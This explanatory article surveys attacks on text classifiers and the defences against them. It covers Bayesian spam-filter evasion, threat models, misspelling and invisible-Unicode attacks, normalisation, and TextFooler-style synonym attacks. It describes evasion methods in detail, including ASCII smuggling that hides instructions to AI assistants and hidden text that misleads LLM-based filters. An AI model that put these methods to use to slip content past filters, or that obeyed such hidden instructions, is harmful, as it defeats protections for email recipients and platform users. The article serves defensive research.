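# Robustness of text classifiers to meaning-preserving edits, and what attack research contributes to defence

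## What meaning-preserving edits are and why classifiers should withstand them

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories, usually with a probability for each. For example, an email filter separates spam from wanted mail, and a review classifier sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Most classifiers learn from texts that people have labelled by hand. A training procedure adjusts the model until its answers mostly match the labels. A meaning-preserving edit changes the characters, words or sentence structure of a text in a way that a reader would say leaves its meaning the same. Classifiers often change their answer after such an edit. Since the early 2000s, researchers have built programs that search for such edits, at first to find out how serious the weakness is and increasingly in the hope of using the results to repair it.

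Researchers often experiment on film reviews, where misclassification does little harm. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, list tasks where more is at stake: detecting spam, unreliable news, fake product reviews, hate speech, and sensitive information in company email. More recently, classifiers have been used to check chatbots. Chandler (2025), in *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, describes a bank whose chatbot answers customers' routine questions. A reply that reads as financial advice could make the bank liable, so the bank runs each reply through a text classifier before the customer sees it. Kalyan Veeramachaneni, the MIT researcher whom Chandler interviewed, points out that such systems handle billions of interactions, so an error rate of a few per cent affects millions of them.

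### Spam filters and the first attacks

The problem is older than the neural networks that now dominate the field. By 2003 many people ran "Bayesian" spam filters, which count how often each word occurs in known spam and in legitimate mail and then add up the evidence. In logarithms the sum is

log [P(spam | text) / P(legitimate | text)] = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)],

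where the last term runs over the words of the message. "Viagra" contributes a large positive amount, the name of a colleague a negative one, and the filter blocks the message if the total is high enough. The weakness is visible in the formula. Since every word counts separately, a sender can outweigh two damning words with fifty mildly innocent ones. Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, put it as a rule: the only ways past such a filter are to add good words or to use fewer bad ones. At that time the filters were winning, and Graham's own still had a filtering rate above 99.7%.

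Computerworld's *Uh-oh* reported that spammers were disguising words with spellings such as "V1agra" and "V i a g r a", which most recipients understand at once but simple word-blocking software may miss. Similar tricks were still appearing in email attacks in 2026. The report drew on a talk by John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the open-source filter POPFile. In *The Spammer's Compendium* (2003), he had already observed that spammers were responding to filters that learn. According to Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), he sent himself one message 10,000 times, each time with a fixed number of random words added, and used the copies that got through to train a second, "evil" filter, which learned which words helped. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu judged that this was too much work for reaching a single user but might be worthwhile against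 a large group that shares one filter configuration. Later attacks on neural classifiers also use the classifier's outputs to search automatically for a version of the text that gets past it and still has the intended effect on the reader.

### What counts as an adversarial example

Let f be the classifier, x a text and y its correct label, and suppose that f(x) = y. An adversarial example is an edited text x′ for which f(x′) ≠ y although the correct label is still y. To specify which edits an attacker may make, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, split the definition into a goal function G(f, x′), which is true when the attacker gets the desired output, and true-or-false constraints C₁(x, x′), …, Cₙ(x, x′), which compare the edited text with the original. An attack searches for an x′ that makes the goal function and every constraint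 true. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong category, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. With only two categories the two are the same, as Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) note in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*.

Morris and colleagues sort the constraints into four kinds and illustrate them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" A semantics constraint requires the meaning to stay the same, which rules out "a winter's day". A grammaticality constraint rules out new errors, such as "Shall I compares thee". An overlap constraint limits how much the characters of the two texts may differ, for instance by capping the number inserted, deleted or replaced. It rules out a version with junk symbols inside "compare" and "5umm3r's" for "summer's", even if a reader can decipher it. A non-suspicion constraint requires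 that the text not look tampered with. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning, but a reader may suspect tampering because "gonna" is out of place in a sonnet.

Attackers do not always need to meet all four conditions. A plagiarist evading a plagiarism checker has to hand in grammatical prose. Someone who distributes pirated PDFs can ignore suspicion, because readers know the file is doctored and do not mind. Graham-Cumming's padded spam kept its advertisement intact but would have failed any strict test of overlap.

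Morris and colleagues open their paper with an example that satisfies the constraints very well. It is a one-line film review, "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." The classifier was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, further trained on reviews from the website Rotten Tomatoes. A strict variant of TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for near-synonyms, replaced "film" with "films", and the added letter flipped the predicted sentiment. The plural is slightly odd in a review of one film, but no reader would think the sentence recommends the film.

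Attacks that try thousands of edits cannot ask a person about each, so they need an automatic stand-in for sameness of meaning. The usual one is an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for a word or a sentence, arranged so that similar items lie close together. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two embeddings u and v point the same way:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

with 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. The attack accepts an edit if the similarity exceeds a chosen threshold. This is a rough instrument. Word embeddings draw on the company that words keep, and Roth and colleagues point out that opposites keep much the same company, so that "fast" can lie close to "slow". An attacker with a low threshold will accept such swaps and count them as successes.

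Even a perfect test of meaning would not guarantee that the correct label stays the same, because some labels do not depend on meaning. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates Modern from Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" preserves the meaning but may change the correct label, in which case the classifier should change its output too. The same must hold for any task that classifies style, such as telling formal letters from informal ones. Whether a text is spam, hate speech or misinformation does depend mainly on what it conveys, so for these tasks it is reasonable to assume that texts with the same meaning have the same label.

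### Why images were the easier case

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on images, where it seemed easy to ensure that an edit preserved meaning. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, the documentation of a software library for running attacks on text, reproduces a well-known picture of a pig. A classifier labels the picture correctly, but after someone adds a faint pattern of noise, it labels the pig an airliner with great confidence, even though a human viewer sees no difference. With images, the constraint can be a single number, the largest amount by which any pixel may change. If that number is small enough, the correct label cannot have changed, so nobody has to check the edited image.

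Edits to text are usually visible, since there is nothing halfway between "film" and "films". *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) remarks that people notice an altered word far more readily than an altered pixel. Some character changes are exceptions. Roth and colleagues mention replacing a capital I with a lower-case l, or "cl" with "d", which can be almost indistinguishable in one typeface and obvious in another. Researchers have mostly had to settle for edits that keep a text similar to the original. TextAttack separates attacks that aim for visual similarity, by changing a few characters, from attacks that aim for semantic similarity, through paraphrase or synonyms.

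Readers can usually see an edit to text, so somebody has to judge whether it kept the meaning, and for some years hardly anybody did. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) found few works that considered whether the correct output had stayed the same. The visibility of edits may matter less for security than one would think. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real system whose attackers would need a completely undetectable change and could not find a compelling example, even for images. People who watch a pirated boxing match put up with odd cropping, so the pirate only needs to keep the match watchable. Such cropping is the visual counterpart of a meaning-preserving edit.

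### Threat models and measures

A threat model states what attackers know about the classifier, what they may change and what queries they may make to it. Without one, it is unclear what a claim of robustness means. Gilmer and colleagues add that a threat model should also specify what the attacker wants to achieve and whether the defender can respond once the attack has begun. They also distinguish attackers who must get particular content through from those who may send anything that carries the payload. Someone who wants to post a specific threat is the first kind, while a spammer is usually the second and can write a new advertisement from scratch.

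A white-box attack can use the classifier's parameters and gradients. The gradient of the loss (the number that training tries to make small) shows the direction in which the classifier's error grows fastest. If a swap changes the numerical form of the text from e to e′, its estimated effect on the loss is the dot product of the gradient and e′ − e. The attacker can therefore rank all candidate swaps after one backward pass through the model, but the ranking is approximate because the estimate assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate.

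In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the classifier's outputs. If these include probabilities, an attacker who replaces a word and sees the probability of "spam" fall from 0.98 to 0.81 knows that the word mattered, keeps the change and tries the next one. If the classifier returns only its decision, the attacker can't tell which failed attempts came closer to changing it. Each request for an output is called a query, and in practice an attacker may be able to make very few. Gilmer and colleagues observe, for example, that a social media company might ban an account the first time it uploads something prohibited.

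Three measures recur. Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary, unedited test texts. Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack finds an adversarial example. After-attack accuracy is the share of all test texts that the classifier still gets right once the attack has done its work. Take 100 texts, of which the classifier gets 90 right, and an attack that flips 60 of those. Clean accuracy is 90%, attack success is 60/90 or 67%, and after-attack accuracy is 30/100 or 30%. In general

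after-attack accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

TextAttack describes a real run of the same kind, which used DeepWordBug, an attack that introduces small misspellings, against an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads a text in sequence. The model classified 157 of 200 film reviews correctly before the attack. The attack flipped 128 of these, a success rate of 81.5%, and left an after-attack accuracy of 29/200, or 14.5%. On average, it changed 15.5% of the words and used 32.7 queries per review.

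Attack success rate and after-attack accuracy can each mislead when read alone. A classifier that labels every message "not spam" is useless, but no edit can change its answer, so its attack success rate is zero. On a test set that is half spam, its after-attack accuracy is 50%, better than the 30% in the example above. A defence that lowers the success rate may have made the classifier more discerning or merely less responsive to the text, and only the clean accuracy, reported alongside the success rate, can help distinguish these cases.

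### Three arguments for robustness, and what can be said against them

The most obvious reason to want robustness is that some people want to get a text past a classifier and can easily reword it. The history of spam shows that they do. Critics question whether real attackers use the methods studied in the research literature. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues say that "abundant real-world evidence" suggests attackers use simple tactics. The criticism persists in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which objects to attacks that assume access to a model's gradients, though it concerns network intrusion detection rather than text.

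Chen and colleagues ran published attacks against BERT-base, the smaller standard version of BERT, and gave each attack only the classifier's decision, which is all a person posting on a website would see. TextFooler flipped 0.2% of the texts in a spam collection and 10.4% in a collection of hateful and offensive tweets. The researchers also built a deliberately crude attack from the tricks of ordinary users, which flipped only 1.1% of the spam collection but 72.4% of the tweets. On the tweets, it needed fewer than 19 queries on average, against 78 for TextFooler. Human annotators scored, on a scale up to 2, how well the abusive content had survived, and gave the crude attack 1.98 and TextFooler 0.87.

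The objection therefore holds against many published methods, but it does not defeat the argument for robustness, at least for abusive posts. The danger also varies so much from task to task that a general figure for "the robustness of BERT" would mean very little. These results are a good reason to follow Apruzzese and colleagues' recommendation that threat models start from the attacker's costs.

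Classifiers should also withstand these edits for the sake of honest users, who reword all the time without thinking about the classifier. Two customers with the same complaint will write it differently, and if the bank's software forwards one message and discards the other, the second customer has a grievance even though nobody attacked anything. A natural objection is that ordinary accuracy already covers this case, because a test set contains texts in all sorts of wordings and honest users will meet the errors it reveals. Gilmer and colleagues press this objection with what they call the test set attack, in which the attacker submits ordinary, unmodified inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences lower clean accuracy, which makes this attack more effective.

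Ian Goodfellow, one of the authors of that same paper, dissents from his colleagues on how to weigh the two kinds of error. He holds that developers should estimate the conditions under which the classifier will actually run, including how often an attacker is present. The trade can be put in a line. If a defence costs L points of clean accuracy and gains G points of accuracy under attack, and a share p of all inputs comes from attackers, the defence reduces the total number of errors when

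p > L / (L + G).

If a defence loses 2 points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains 20 on attacks, it improves overall accuracy only when attackers send more than 9% of the inputs. In a comparison of image classifiers that Goodfellow cites, the break-even point for one defended model was 7.1%. The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they seldom are. Losing an important email, for example, is worse than seeing one advertisement.

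The objection is largely right for honest users, because they do not search for the worst possible rewording. A classifier may correctly handle 99 of 100 natural paraphrases of a text and still fail against an attacker who searches for the hundredth. The test set does not measure consistency, since it rarely contains two wordings of the same message. Anyone who cares about treating customers consistently should therefore measure how often ordinary paraphrases change the answer, and should be wary of giving up accuracy on unedited text to gain resistance to attacks.

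Robustness also bears on what a classifier has learned. If adding a single letter changes its classification of a film review from negative to positive, it was evidently not relying on the review's advice to skip the film. Attacks can therefore help diagnose what a classifier relies on. Chen and colleagues list explanation as a separate use of adversarial texts, alongside security, evaluation and supplying training data, and complain that researchers confuse these uses. Diagnosis is difficult because even a very accurate classifier makes errors that an attack can find. A text with ten replaceable words and five synonyms for each has 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, variants. A classifier that errs on one variant in a million, an excellent record by ordinary standards, still gets about 60 of them wrong, and a thorough search will find one. Gilmer and colleagues report an artificial high-dimensional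 dataset on which an adversary could reliably find errors even though the error rate on test data was below one in a hundred million. Nobody has proved that error rate and vulnerability to attack are as tightly related for real images, let alone for text, but the lesson carries over that the existence of an adversarial example shows only that the classifier is imperfect.

Some changes in a classifier's prediction may also come from a flawed edit rather than a weakness in the classifier. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people because there were doubts about whether altered texts would get past human readers.

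Errors help diagnose a classifier when they are easy to find and recur. Goodfellow names the relevant properties: whether an error is easy to find, whether different models share it, and whether it is highly repeatable. Swapping "film" for "films" is of little diagnostic use if it changes the label of one review in ten thousand, but if it changes one in five, the classifier has attached a sentiment to the plural, which a developer can address.

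### From attack to retraining

The hope of turning attacks into defences rests on adversarial training: training a classifier on adversarial examples, with their correct labels, so that it learns to resist them. Shaw, Ansari and Ekin (2025), in *Adversarial natural language processing*, class it among the proactive defences, as opposed to those that try to detect a manipulated text on arrival. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on the training texts small. In its ideal form adversarial training replaces each text x by the worst member of S(x), the set of permitted edits of x:

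minimise over θ the average of max { loss(f_θ(x′), y) : x′ in S(x) }.

Nobody can try every edit in S(x) for a long text, so in practice researchers approximate the maximum with the worst edit an attack finds. Certified robustness is stricter because it requires a mathematical guarantee that no edit in a defined set changes the classifier's answer on a given text.

In practice, this is a loop. Developers train the classifier and record its clean accuracy. They attack it and collect the adversarial examples, preferably having a person remove those that changed the meaning. They add the rest to the training data with the correct labels and train again. Then they run a new attack on the retrained classifier, which is the easiest step to skip. Testing it on the old adversarial examples is not enough, because a classifier can learn those particular texts, or the patterns of one attack, and remain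 vulnerable to other edits.

Wittel and Wu carried out an early and very partial version of this in 2004. They took a short spam message that two filters easily recognised and padded it with common English words, making 1,000 variants for each amount of padding. One filter, CRM114, let none of them through. The other, SpamBayes, accepted 943 of the 1,000 messages with 100 words of padding as legitimate. After Wittel and Wu added the original, unpadded message to its training data, that number fell to 735. With 200 words of padding, SpamBayes accepted all 1,000 both before and after retraining. Retraining on the padded messages themselves might have worked better. Wittel and Wu left this for future study, along with the likely side effect that a filter trained to associate common English words with spam may start to block ordinary mail.

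How long a repair lasts depends on whether the attacker adapts to it. Gilmer and colleagues explain that if the attacker follows a fixed recipe that ignores the defender's model, the kind of text it produces stays the same, so the defender can collect a sample and learn to recognise it. An attacker who can study the retrained classifier can change the recipe in response. An adaptive attack is one designed or tuned with knowledge of the defence. In image research, a handful of papers used such attacks to show that 18 published defences were weaker than first reported. Wittel and Wu expected spammers to adopt a new method only if the gain seemed to exceed the effort. If so, a spam filter that a determined expert could beat may still be good enough for the mail it receives.

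## Misspellings and invisible characters in email and content filters

Misspellings and invisible characters leave little doubt about what a text means. A reader who sees "beuatiful" in a film review corrects it, often without noticing, and can't see a character that the screen doesn't display. These edits also have the longest record of real use, from "V1agra" in 2003 to a phishing campaign that sent more than two million altered messages on its busiest days in 2026.

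### How one character changes the input

Before a neural classifier processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens and looks each one up in a fixed list, where every entry has its own embedding. In older models, the entries are whole words. Any word missing from the list becomes the same "unknown" token, so a misspelt "beautiful" gives the classifier almost no information. BERT and most later models also list fragments of words. Their tokenizers usually keep a common word whole but split an unfamiliar string into fragments. "Beuatiful" might become "be", "ua", "ti" and "ful", whose embeddings the model learned mostly from other words.

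Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, found that BERT, which splits unfamiliar words into fragments, was more vulnerable to misspellings than a word-level model, even though fragments preserve some of the word. When an attacker could change one character per review, the word-level model's accuracy fell from 79.2% to 58.6%, while BERT's fell from 90.3% to 45.8%. The researchers argue that fragments give the attacker more choice. There are about 200 ways to insert one letter inside "beautiful". A word-level model turns nearly all of them into the same unknown token, so if the first attempt fails, the others will too. Each may be a different input to BERT, so the attacker has more chances to find one that works.

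### A word recogniser in front of the classifier

The attacker in these experiments may add a letter, drop one, swap two adjacent letters or replace a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. The attacker cannot change the first or last letter of a word, words shorter than four letters, or very common words such as "the". Pruthi and colleagues took these rules from psychological studies in which people could still read words whose inner letters were jumbled. To check that the edits preserved meaning, they had people judge the sentiment of 50 altered reviews that the classifier got wrong and 50 unaltered ones. People identified the original sentiment in 48 of the altered reviews and 49 of the unaltered ones. The sample is small, but few attacks on text preserve meaning as well.

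The attack tries each permitted edit until one changes the answer. If none does, it keeps the edit that lowered the classifier's confidence most and looks for a second. This requires many queries and access to the classifier's probabilities, so the results are close to the worst case rather than what a typical spammer would achieve. The search doesn't try every pair of edits, so accuracy in the true worst case may be lower.

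The researchers tried several defences on BERT. The figures are percentages of short film reviews classified correctly.

| Defence | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Training on random misspellings | 90.2 | 41.0 | 15.8 |
| Adversarial training | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| Ordinary spell checker | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Word recogniser, unknown words left as they are | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
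| Word recogniser with a second, general recogniser | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Word recogniser, unknown words replaced by "a" | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

Adversarial training had almost no effect against one type of edit and made the models more vulnerable to two others. The retrained models had low error on their training data but failed when the attacker misspelt words that had not been misspelt in that data. This is early evidence against retraining as a way to turn attacks into defences, at least where the attacker has so many possible edits.

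The word recogniser makes better use of the same knowledge. It is a separate, small neural network that predicts the correct word at each position in a possibly misspelt sentence, and the classifier then works on the predicted words. Pruthi and colleagues trained it on film reviews that they had misspelt artificially. Each misspelt word came with its correct form, whereas adversarial training supplies only one label for a whole review. The recogniser represents a word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters between, so "beautiful" and "beuatiful" have the same representation. Swapping letters inside a word therefore left accuracy unchanged at 88.3%, but added letters remained the hardest case.

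The most accurate recogniser did not give the best protection. A recogniser that knows only 10,000 words has to do something with the rest. Handing them to a second recogniser, trained on a larger collection of reviews, gave the lowest error rate, 6.9% of words against 10.6% for the version that replaced them with "a". Yet the cruder version protected BERT better. Pruthi and colleagues account for this with a quantity they call sensitivity. If W is the recogniser and s′₁, …, s′ₙ are the permitted edits of a sentence, then

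sensitivity = average over sentences of [number of different outputs among W(s′₁), …, W(s′ₙ)] / n,

where two outputs count as different only if the classifier would receive different inputs. Leaving unknown words unchanged gave a sensitivity of 30.3% for models that work on fragments or characters, and replacing them with "a" gave 11.3%. An attacker gains nothing from trying 200 misspellings if they all come out as the same word, even the wrong word.

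On film reviews, accuracy fell by only 2 points on ordinary text and rose by 29.2 points under a one-character attack. By the break-even formula given earlier, that is a net gain once attackers send more than about 6.4% of the texts. The loss was larger in a second test, on deciding whether two sentences paraphrase each other. There the cruder recogniser lowered BERT's accuracy on unattacked text from 89% to 84%, because it replaced correctly spelt names that were outside its vocabulary. Names matter much more when comparing two sentences than when judging whether a review is favourable.

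### Attackers who do not keep to the rules

One or two edits per review is a mild attack. In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) let the attacker put a typo in every word. If each of ten words has 100 possible typos, the sentence has about 10²⁰ variants. Against a simple attack of this kind, BERT was right on only 35.3% of texts when Pruthi's recogniser preprocessed them, and on 12.2% when BERT was instead trained on random typos, averaged over six language tasks.

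Jones and colleagues' own defence sorts the vocabulary into groups in advance and replaces every word, and every typo of it, with the label of its group, without trying to recover the right word. But different words can share a typo. "Aut" could come from "at" or from "aunt", so either the two words go into one group and the classifier can no longer tell them apart, or some typo ends up in the wrong group. Jones and colleagues call the two aims stability (all typos of a word get the same label) and fidelity (different words keep different labels). Putting the whole vocabulary into one group would give perfect stability, but the classifier would be useless. They compromise by favouring frequent words and accepting more confusion among rare ones.

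Since each word can now turn into only one label or a few, a computer can usually check every version of the sentence that the classifier could receive. Accuracy under this check averaged 71.3%. This is a stronger kind of result than the 35.3%, which a better search might have lowered, because the check covers every typo in the permitted family. It does not cover typos outside that family.

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that both defences, placed in front of BERT, held up against an attack called Charmer only while the attacker obeyed rules such as leaving a word's first and last letters alone and never altering the same word twice. Without the rules, the attack success rate was 100%, and lifting just the ban on changing first letters or the ban on changing last letters raised it sharply. Some of the extra successes may come from edits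 that change the meaning, since changing a first letter can turn "bad" into "sad". But people read "peautiful" without trouble, and an attacker has no reason to follow an experiment's rules. Even old spam tricks break them. The 1 in "V1agra" is far from the I on a keyboard, and a program that splits text at spaces turns "V i a g r a" into six one-letter words.

There are two main ways to prepare classifiers for a wider range of misspellings, though neither can predict which ones spammers will invent next. One is to collect misspellings that people really use. *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022) extracted more than 600,000 respellings from text people had written, taking account of how words sound as well as how they look, and used them both to attack classifiers and to train more robust ones. The other is to build tolerance of misspellings into the embeddings. *RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and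 colleagues, 2023) describes a Google system that replaces the usual list of tokens by encoding the characters of each word and mapping them to 256 numbers. The system is trained on pairs of words, which is meant to make the result resistant to typos. The paper reports much better resistance to typos and character attacks than with standard encodings.

How much these edits threaten a filter depends on how hard the attacker searches. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, trained DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, to recognise spam text messages and reached 98.75% accuracy. They then applied a fixed series of edits to a few spam messages: misspellings such as "netw0rk cust0mer" for "network customer", extra spaces, and a polite closing phrase. The edits did not change the classifier's label from spam to legitimate for any message they showed. Because they did not search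 for edits that worked, the result does not show that the classifier would withstand a persistent attacker. It does suggest that untested misspellings alone may not get a message past even a small modern classifier.

### Characters that readers cannot see

Readers can see a misspelling, but Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, lets attackers change text without changing how it looks. It had 143,859 characters in 2021, and the same visible text can be stored in many ways. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) studied four ways to exploit this. An attacker can insert invisible characters, or replace a letter with a look-alike from another alphabet, such as the Cyrillic "а" for the Latin "a". An attacker can also use control characters meant for Hebrew and Arabic to display letters in a different order from the one stored, or insert a backspace character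 that hides a letter on screen but leaves it in the data.

Each of these edits changes the tokens. An invisible character in the middle of a word may split it into two shorter words with an unknown token between them, and a Cyrillic letter may make a familiar word unknown. The model receives reordered text in its stored order, which can be gibberish, and it receives "deleted" letters along with the rest.

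Boucher and colleagues needed only the outputs of the systems they attacked. Their program started with 32 random combinations of edits, kept those that did the most damage, recombined them and repeated this up to ten times. IBM's open-source classifier for abusive comments gave "You are a coward and a fool" a 96.8% probability of being toxic before the attack and 8.2% after it, though the sentence looked the same on the screen. Across 250 toxic sentences, look-alikes, reorderings and deletions cut the classifier's performance by up to 75%. In a separate test, on a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, the attack could force a chosen answer in up to 80.0% of attempts with five edits. When the program received only the model's decision, the figure was 79.6%, so hiding the probabilities gave hardly any protection.

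Invisible characters had no effect on IBM's classifier or on a sentiment classifier. The tokenizers probably discarded those characters, which would have protected the models unintentionally. Deletions are also less of a threat than the laboratory results suggest, because copying text from a screen usually omits the deleted characters, so the attacker has to submit the raw data directly.

Spammers already knew these techniques. Developers of the SpamAssassin filter were discussing invisible characters in 2018, after finding them in extortion emails. Boucher and colleagues added an automatic search and found that systems from Google, Microsoft, Facebook and others were vulnerable to the resulting attacks.

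### Two email campaigns in 2026

By 2025 invisible characters had also become well known as a way to hide instructions to AI assistants. Unicode contains a disused set of invisible characters that duplicates those on an ordinary English keyboard. Researchers showed that someone could use them to write instructions in a web page or an email, where an AI assistant would read and perhaps obey them without the user seeing them. They called this ASCII smuggling, after the old standard for English characters.

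*ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, Microsoft, September 2026) describes an email campaign that Microsoft found while looking for hidden instructions to AI systems. Its detection rule fired on about 21,000 messages on 8 February and more than 1.3 million the next day. The messages offered business loans and credit, and contained no instructions to any AI. The senders had put a single invisible character inside words such as "funding", so that a filter searching for the word would miss it and a tokenizer might split it. The campaign peaked at 2.37 million messages on 26 February. It nearly stopped at weekends, and its heavy use of invisible characters ended after 15 May.

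These figures measure how much the attackers used the trick, not how well it worked. Microsoft says it flagged more than 99% of the messages using protections that did not depend on spotting the invisible characters, such as sender and link reputation or spam classifiers. The rest could still have been up to about 24,000 of the 2.37 million messages in a day, though a check for the characters themselves may have stopped those. ActiveCampaign, the marketing service the senders used to relay their mail, told Microsoft that its own moderation reaches the same verdict on a message with or without invisible characters. The same senders had been active before February without the trick and carried on after dropping it. This fits Wittel and Wu's expectation that spammers keep a method only while it seems worth the effort, but the senders may simply have found a better one.

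The second campaign hid whole paragraphs. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026), published in July, reports more than a million phishing emails since April that promised shop rewards and gift cards. The emails also contained stories and notes about puppies, training and books, which the formatting hid from the recipient. Padding with innocent words also caused problems for Bayesian filters in 2004, but recipients could see the padding then.

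According to Barracuda, the hidden text can also mislead filters built on large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, because they often process an email's source without distinguishing visible text from hidden text. Chatbots also make it easy to write a different harmless story for every email, so a filter can't rely on memorising the filler. Barracuda sells email protection and counts only attacks it detected, so its report is good evidence that the method is common but weaker evidence that it gets past well-built filters. Barracuda mainly advises analysing what the recipient sees and treating a large difference between that and the source as suspicious.

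### Normalisation and what it costs

The remedy for most of these tricks is normalisation, which means converting a text to a standard form before classifying it. Let N be the conversion and f the classifier. If an edit turns x into x′ but N(x′) = N(x), then

f(N(x′)) = f(N(x)),

and the edit cannot change the answer. This holds for any classifier, without retraining, and it holds against an attacker who knows exactly what N does. Adversarial training offers nothing comparable. Misspellings resist the method because "aut" has no single correct form, but an invisible character inside "funding" has no business there, and removing it gives back the original word exactly.

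The simplest N removes any character that appears on a list. Look-alikes need a table that maps each one to its usual counterpart. The Unicode Consortium publishes such tables, one for characters that are meant to look the same and another for characters that people commonly confuse, as *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) explains. Such a table is hard to complete because there are so many characters, and even a capable language model still needs one. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) found that the most popular chatbots recognise many look-alikes as the intended character, but that most failed on one version of the digit 7 that people read easily.

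Neither stripping nor mapping helps against Barracuda's hidden stories, because they consist of ordinary letters. A filter has to render the message as the recipient would see it and read the text from the image with optical character recognition (OCR). Microsoft's email filter can do this. When Boucher and colleagues tried OCR on a translation system, it stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used look-alikes. It also lowered the quality score of ordinary translations by 6.2%, because OCR makes mistakes on clean text too. Using it in a filter also takes extra computing for every message.

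Classifiers that read text through OCR are open to visual attacks. In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) scattered small accents over English sentences. The accuracy of IBM's classifier for abusive comments, now working behind OCR, fell from 87.6% to below 50% with two accents per sentence and to 31.8% with five. When 194 people read a selection of the sentences, more than 90% of them correctly judged each of the six that had fooled the classifier. The researchers' remedy is again to strip characters, this time the accents that Unicode stores separately. Normalisation therefore keeps working against the edits it was built for and has to be extended when attackers find others, but it needs updating less often than a classifier that is retrained against every new misspelling.

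However, N sometimes removes part of the message. Persian spelling depends on an invisible character that keeps apart two letters that would otherwise join, and many emoji depend on another that holds their parts together. Replacing Cyrillic letters with Latin ones reveals disguised English words but also corrupts Russian ones. A filter that removes every accent merges the German words "schon" ("already") and "schön" ("beautiful"). Removing only the separately stored marks does less harm, because common accented letters usually have a character of their own, but some software stores "ö" as an "o" followed by a mark. Removing accents also changes people's names, which they may mind more. A filter can avoid most of this damage by choosing its rules according to the language of the message, and by normalising a copy for the classifier while delivering the original unchanged, although the classifier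 still can't use information that the copy lacks.

Normalising text can also remove evidence of the attack. In one test by Hummel and colleagues, DistilBERT missed a spam message in its original form. Replacing letters with digits raised the spam probability to nearly 1, presumably because honest people seldom write that way, and normalising the text brought it back to nearly 0. A filter should therefore record what it removed and pass that on as a separate signal. ActiveCampaign says it treats heavy use of invisible characters as suspicious in itself, and Microsoft recommends the same. But the first version of Microsoft's rule kept flagging harmless emails, all of which contained the flag of England, Scotland or Wales. Unicode encodes those three emoji using the same invisible characters.

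## TextFooler and the first attempts to train on synonym attacks

A filter can strip an invisible character or correct a misspelling because neither belongs in the text. It can't spot a synonym the same way, since "dull" and "drab" are both ordinary words. It could replace every word with a standard synonym, but that would also erase differences that matter, such as that between "decent" and "superb". Researchers therefore tried to make the classifier itself more tolerant by attacking it with synonyms and training it on the results.

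### The genetic attack

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) described an early program of this kind in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*. It needs only the classifier's probabilities and borrows its method from natural selection. The program makes 60 copies of a text and swaps one word in each for a near-synonym, using a language model to reject words that don't fit their neighbours. It then scores each copy by the probability the classifier gives the wrong label. High-scoring copies are more likely to become parents. Each child takes every word at random from either parent, and the program then swaps one more word. It stops when a copy fools the classifier, or after 20 generations.

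The target was an LSTM that classified IMDb film reviews with 90% accuracy. The attack succeeded on 97% of the reviews the LSTM had classified correctly, changing 14.7% of the words on average. In one review, "terrible acting" became "horrific acting" and "kids" became "youngsters". When the researchers made the same kind of swap one after another, without breeding, they succeeded on only 52%.

Twenty volunteers read 100 of the altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment. They rated the difference between the original and altered versions at 2.23 on average, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). That is close to the scale's midpoint of 2.5, though Alzantot and colleagues call the difference small.

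In an early attempt at a defence, the researchers also generated 1,000 adversarial examples from the training reviews, added them to the 25,000 originals and trained a new classifier from scratch. It classified nearly all of those 1,000 correctly but was no more robust than the original classifier on the test set. They may have used so few examples partly because the attack is slow. A successful attack took 43.5 seconds on average, so generating 1,000 examples would take about twelve hours.

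### How TextFooler works

In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduce TextFooler, which first ranks words by their importance to the classifier, then replaces them in that order, keeping each change that helps the attack. It does not maintain a population of candidate texts.

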